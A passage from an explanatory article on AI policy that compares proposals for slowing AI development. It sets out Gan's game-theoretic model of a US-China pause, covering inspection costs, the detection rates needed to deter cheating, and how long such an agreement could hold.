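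Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud providers and government agencies file plans in advance, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would commit. A company could also post a bond, which it would lose if its trigger occurred and it failed to act. Like Gerber and Wichardt's deposit, the bond would have to be larger than what the company could save by doing nothing.

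Someone would have to judge whether the bond's trigger had occurred, and companies prefer vague triggers because they leave more freedom. Within one country, a regulator could insist on clear triggers. Countries have gone less far, but in his November essay Amodei welcomes an incident hotline that the White House has agreed on with China. A hotline could spread news of an incident quickly, though it commits neither side to any action.

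### Rivals abroad

A national law leaves foreign companies free to race. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, calls the necessary international cooperation "highly unrealistic" at present. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months at most, less than the year or two he wants to gain. He would protect that lead by restricting chip exports and improving defences against model theft, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. He also argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage.

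Lifland disagrees mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe. If it takes many years, a lead of months is not enough, and an agreement with China is probably necessary. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it is serious, then negotiate, and resume slowly only if China seemed determined to race anyway. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

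Gan's model gives some support to both sides. The follower starts six months behind the leader and at first gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. This help fades as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops completely. If the leader uses a 12-month pause for safety research, the worldwide chance of catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%, assuming the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. If it cannot, the chance falls only from 99% to 94%.

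Milder limits can backfire. A rule that makes researchers use an older model, much like Amodei's waiting period, lowers the risk from the leader's own work from 75% to 68%. But if the follower keeps racing, the worldwide risk rises from 80% to 87%, because the rule slows the leader most near the end, when a follower that catches up is itself dangerous.

### How long a mutual pause can last

If both countries pause, each can try to cheat. In Gan's model, they pay for inspections in advance. If inspectors catch the follower before it has caught up, the leader restarts and both countries get the racing payoff of 1.0. If they don't, the follower gets 3.2. Compliance gives it 2.5 before the cost of inspections, so cheating does not pay if the chance of detection is at least

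(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 32%

Over 12 months, this requires inspections that would find a secret programme at a rate of 0.032 a month, or after 31 months on average. The inspections lower each country's payoff by 27 times the monthly rate, or 0.86, to 1.64, which is still better than racing.

The time available to detect cheating shrinks as the pause goes on. Both countries keep building data centres, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A cheating programme that starts later therefore runs faster and needs less time to catch up with the leader, which has paused. Inspectors who take ten months to find cheating are quick enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

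| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Detection rate needed per month | Payoff after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The agreement fails when the payoff drops below 1.0, which happens after 18.9 months. By then the follower needs only 6.89 months to catch up, although its visible distance from the leader has not changed. Gan then varies the assumptions one at a time:

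| Change | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It never holds |

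Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspections for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The direction of the changes is more reliable, and it suggests spending to make inspections cheaper before a pause begins. If inspections cost half as much, even two countries with equal computing power could start an agreement, provided one was still six months behind in capability.

The 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a follower that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 10% would require an initial detection rate of about 0.19 a month, more than three times what either country would pay for. Critics who call verification too weak are therefore right if it is meant to make a secret programme nearly impossible, but not necessarily if it only has to make one unprofitable.

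The leader's threat to restart is more credible than most threats in climate agreements, because restarting gives it a payoff of 1.0 and waiting gives it 0.6. These payoffs assume that a race carries a 40% risk. If a race from the start of the pause instead carries the 80% risk in Gan's main scenario, the leader would rather keep waiting than join the race, and inspections cannot deter a follower that knows this. Safety research during the pause makes a race less deadly, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, and the agreement then holds until month 10.4.

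Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that a country which starts cheating cannot stop, so the two sides cannot forgive the breach and resume the pause. The model further assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it, even briefly. If all that matters is instead who first builds AI that surpasses human experts in every field, a breakout by this follower would not be decisive, because the leader would still build it first, in month 39.6, even if it did nothing until its 36-month pause ended.
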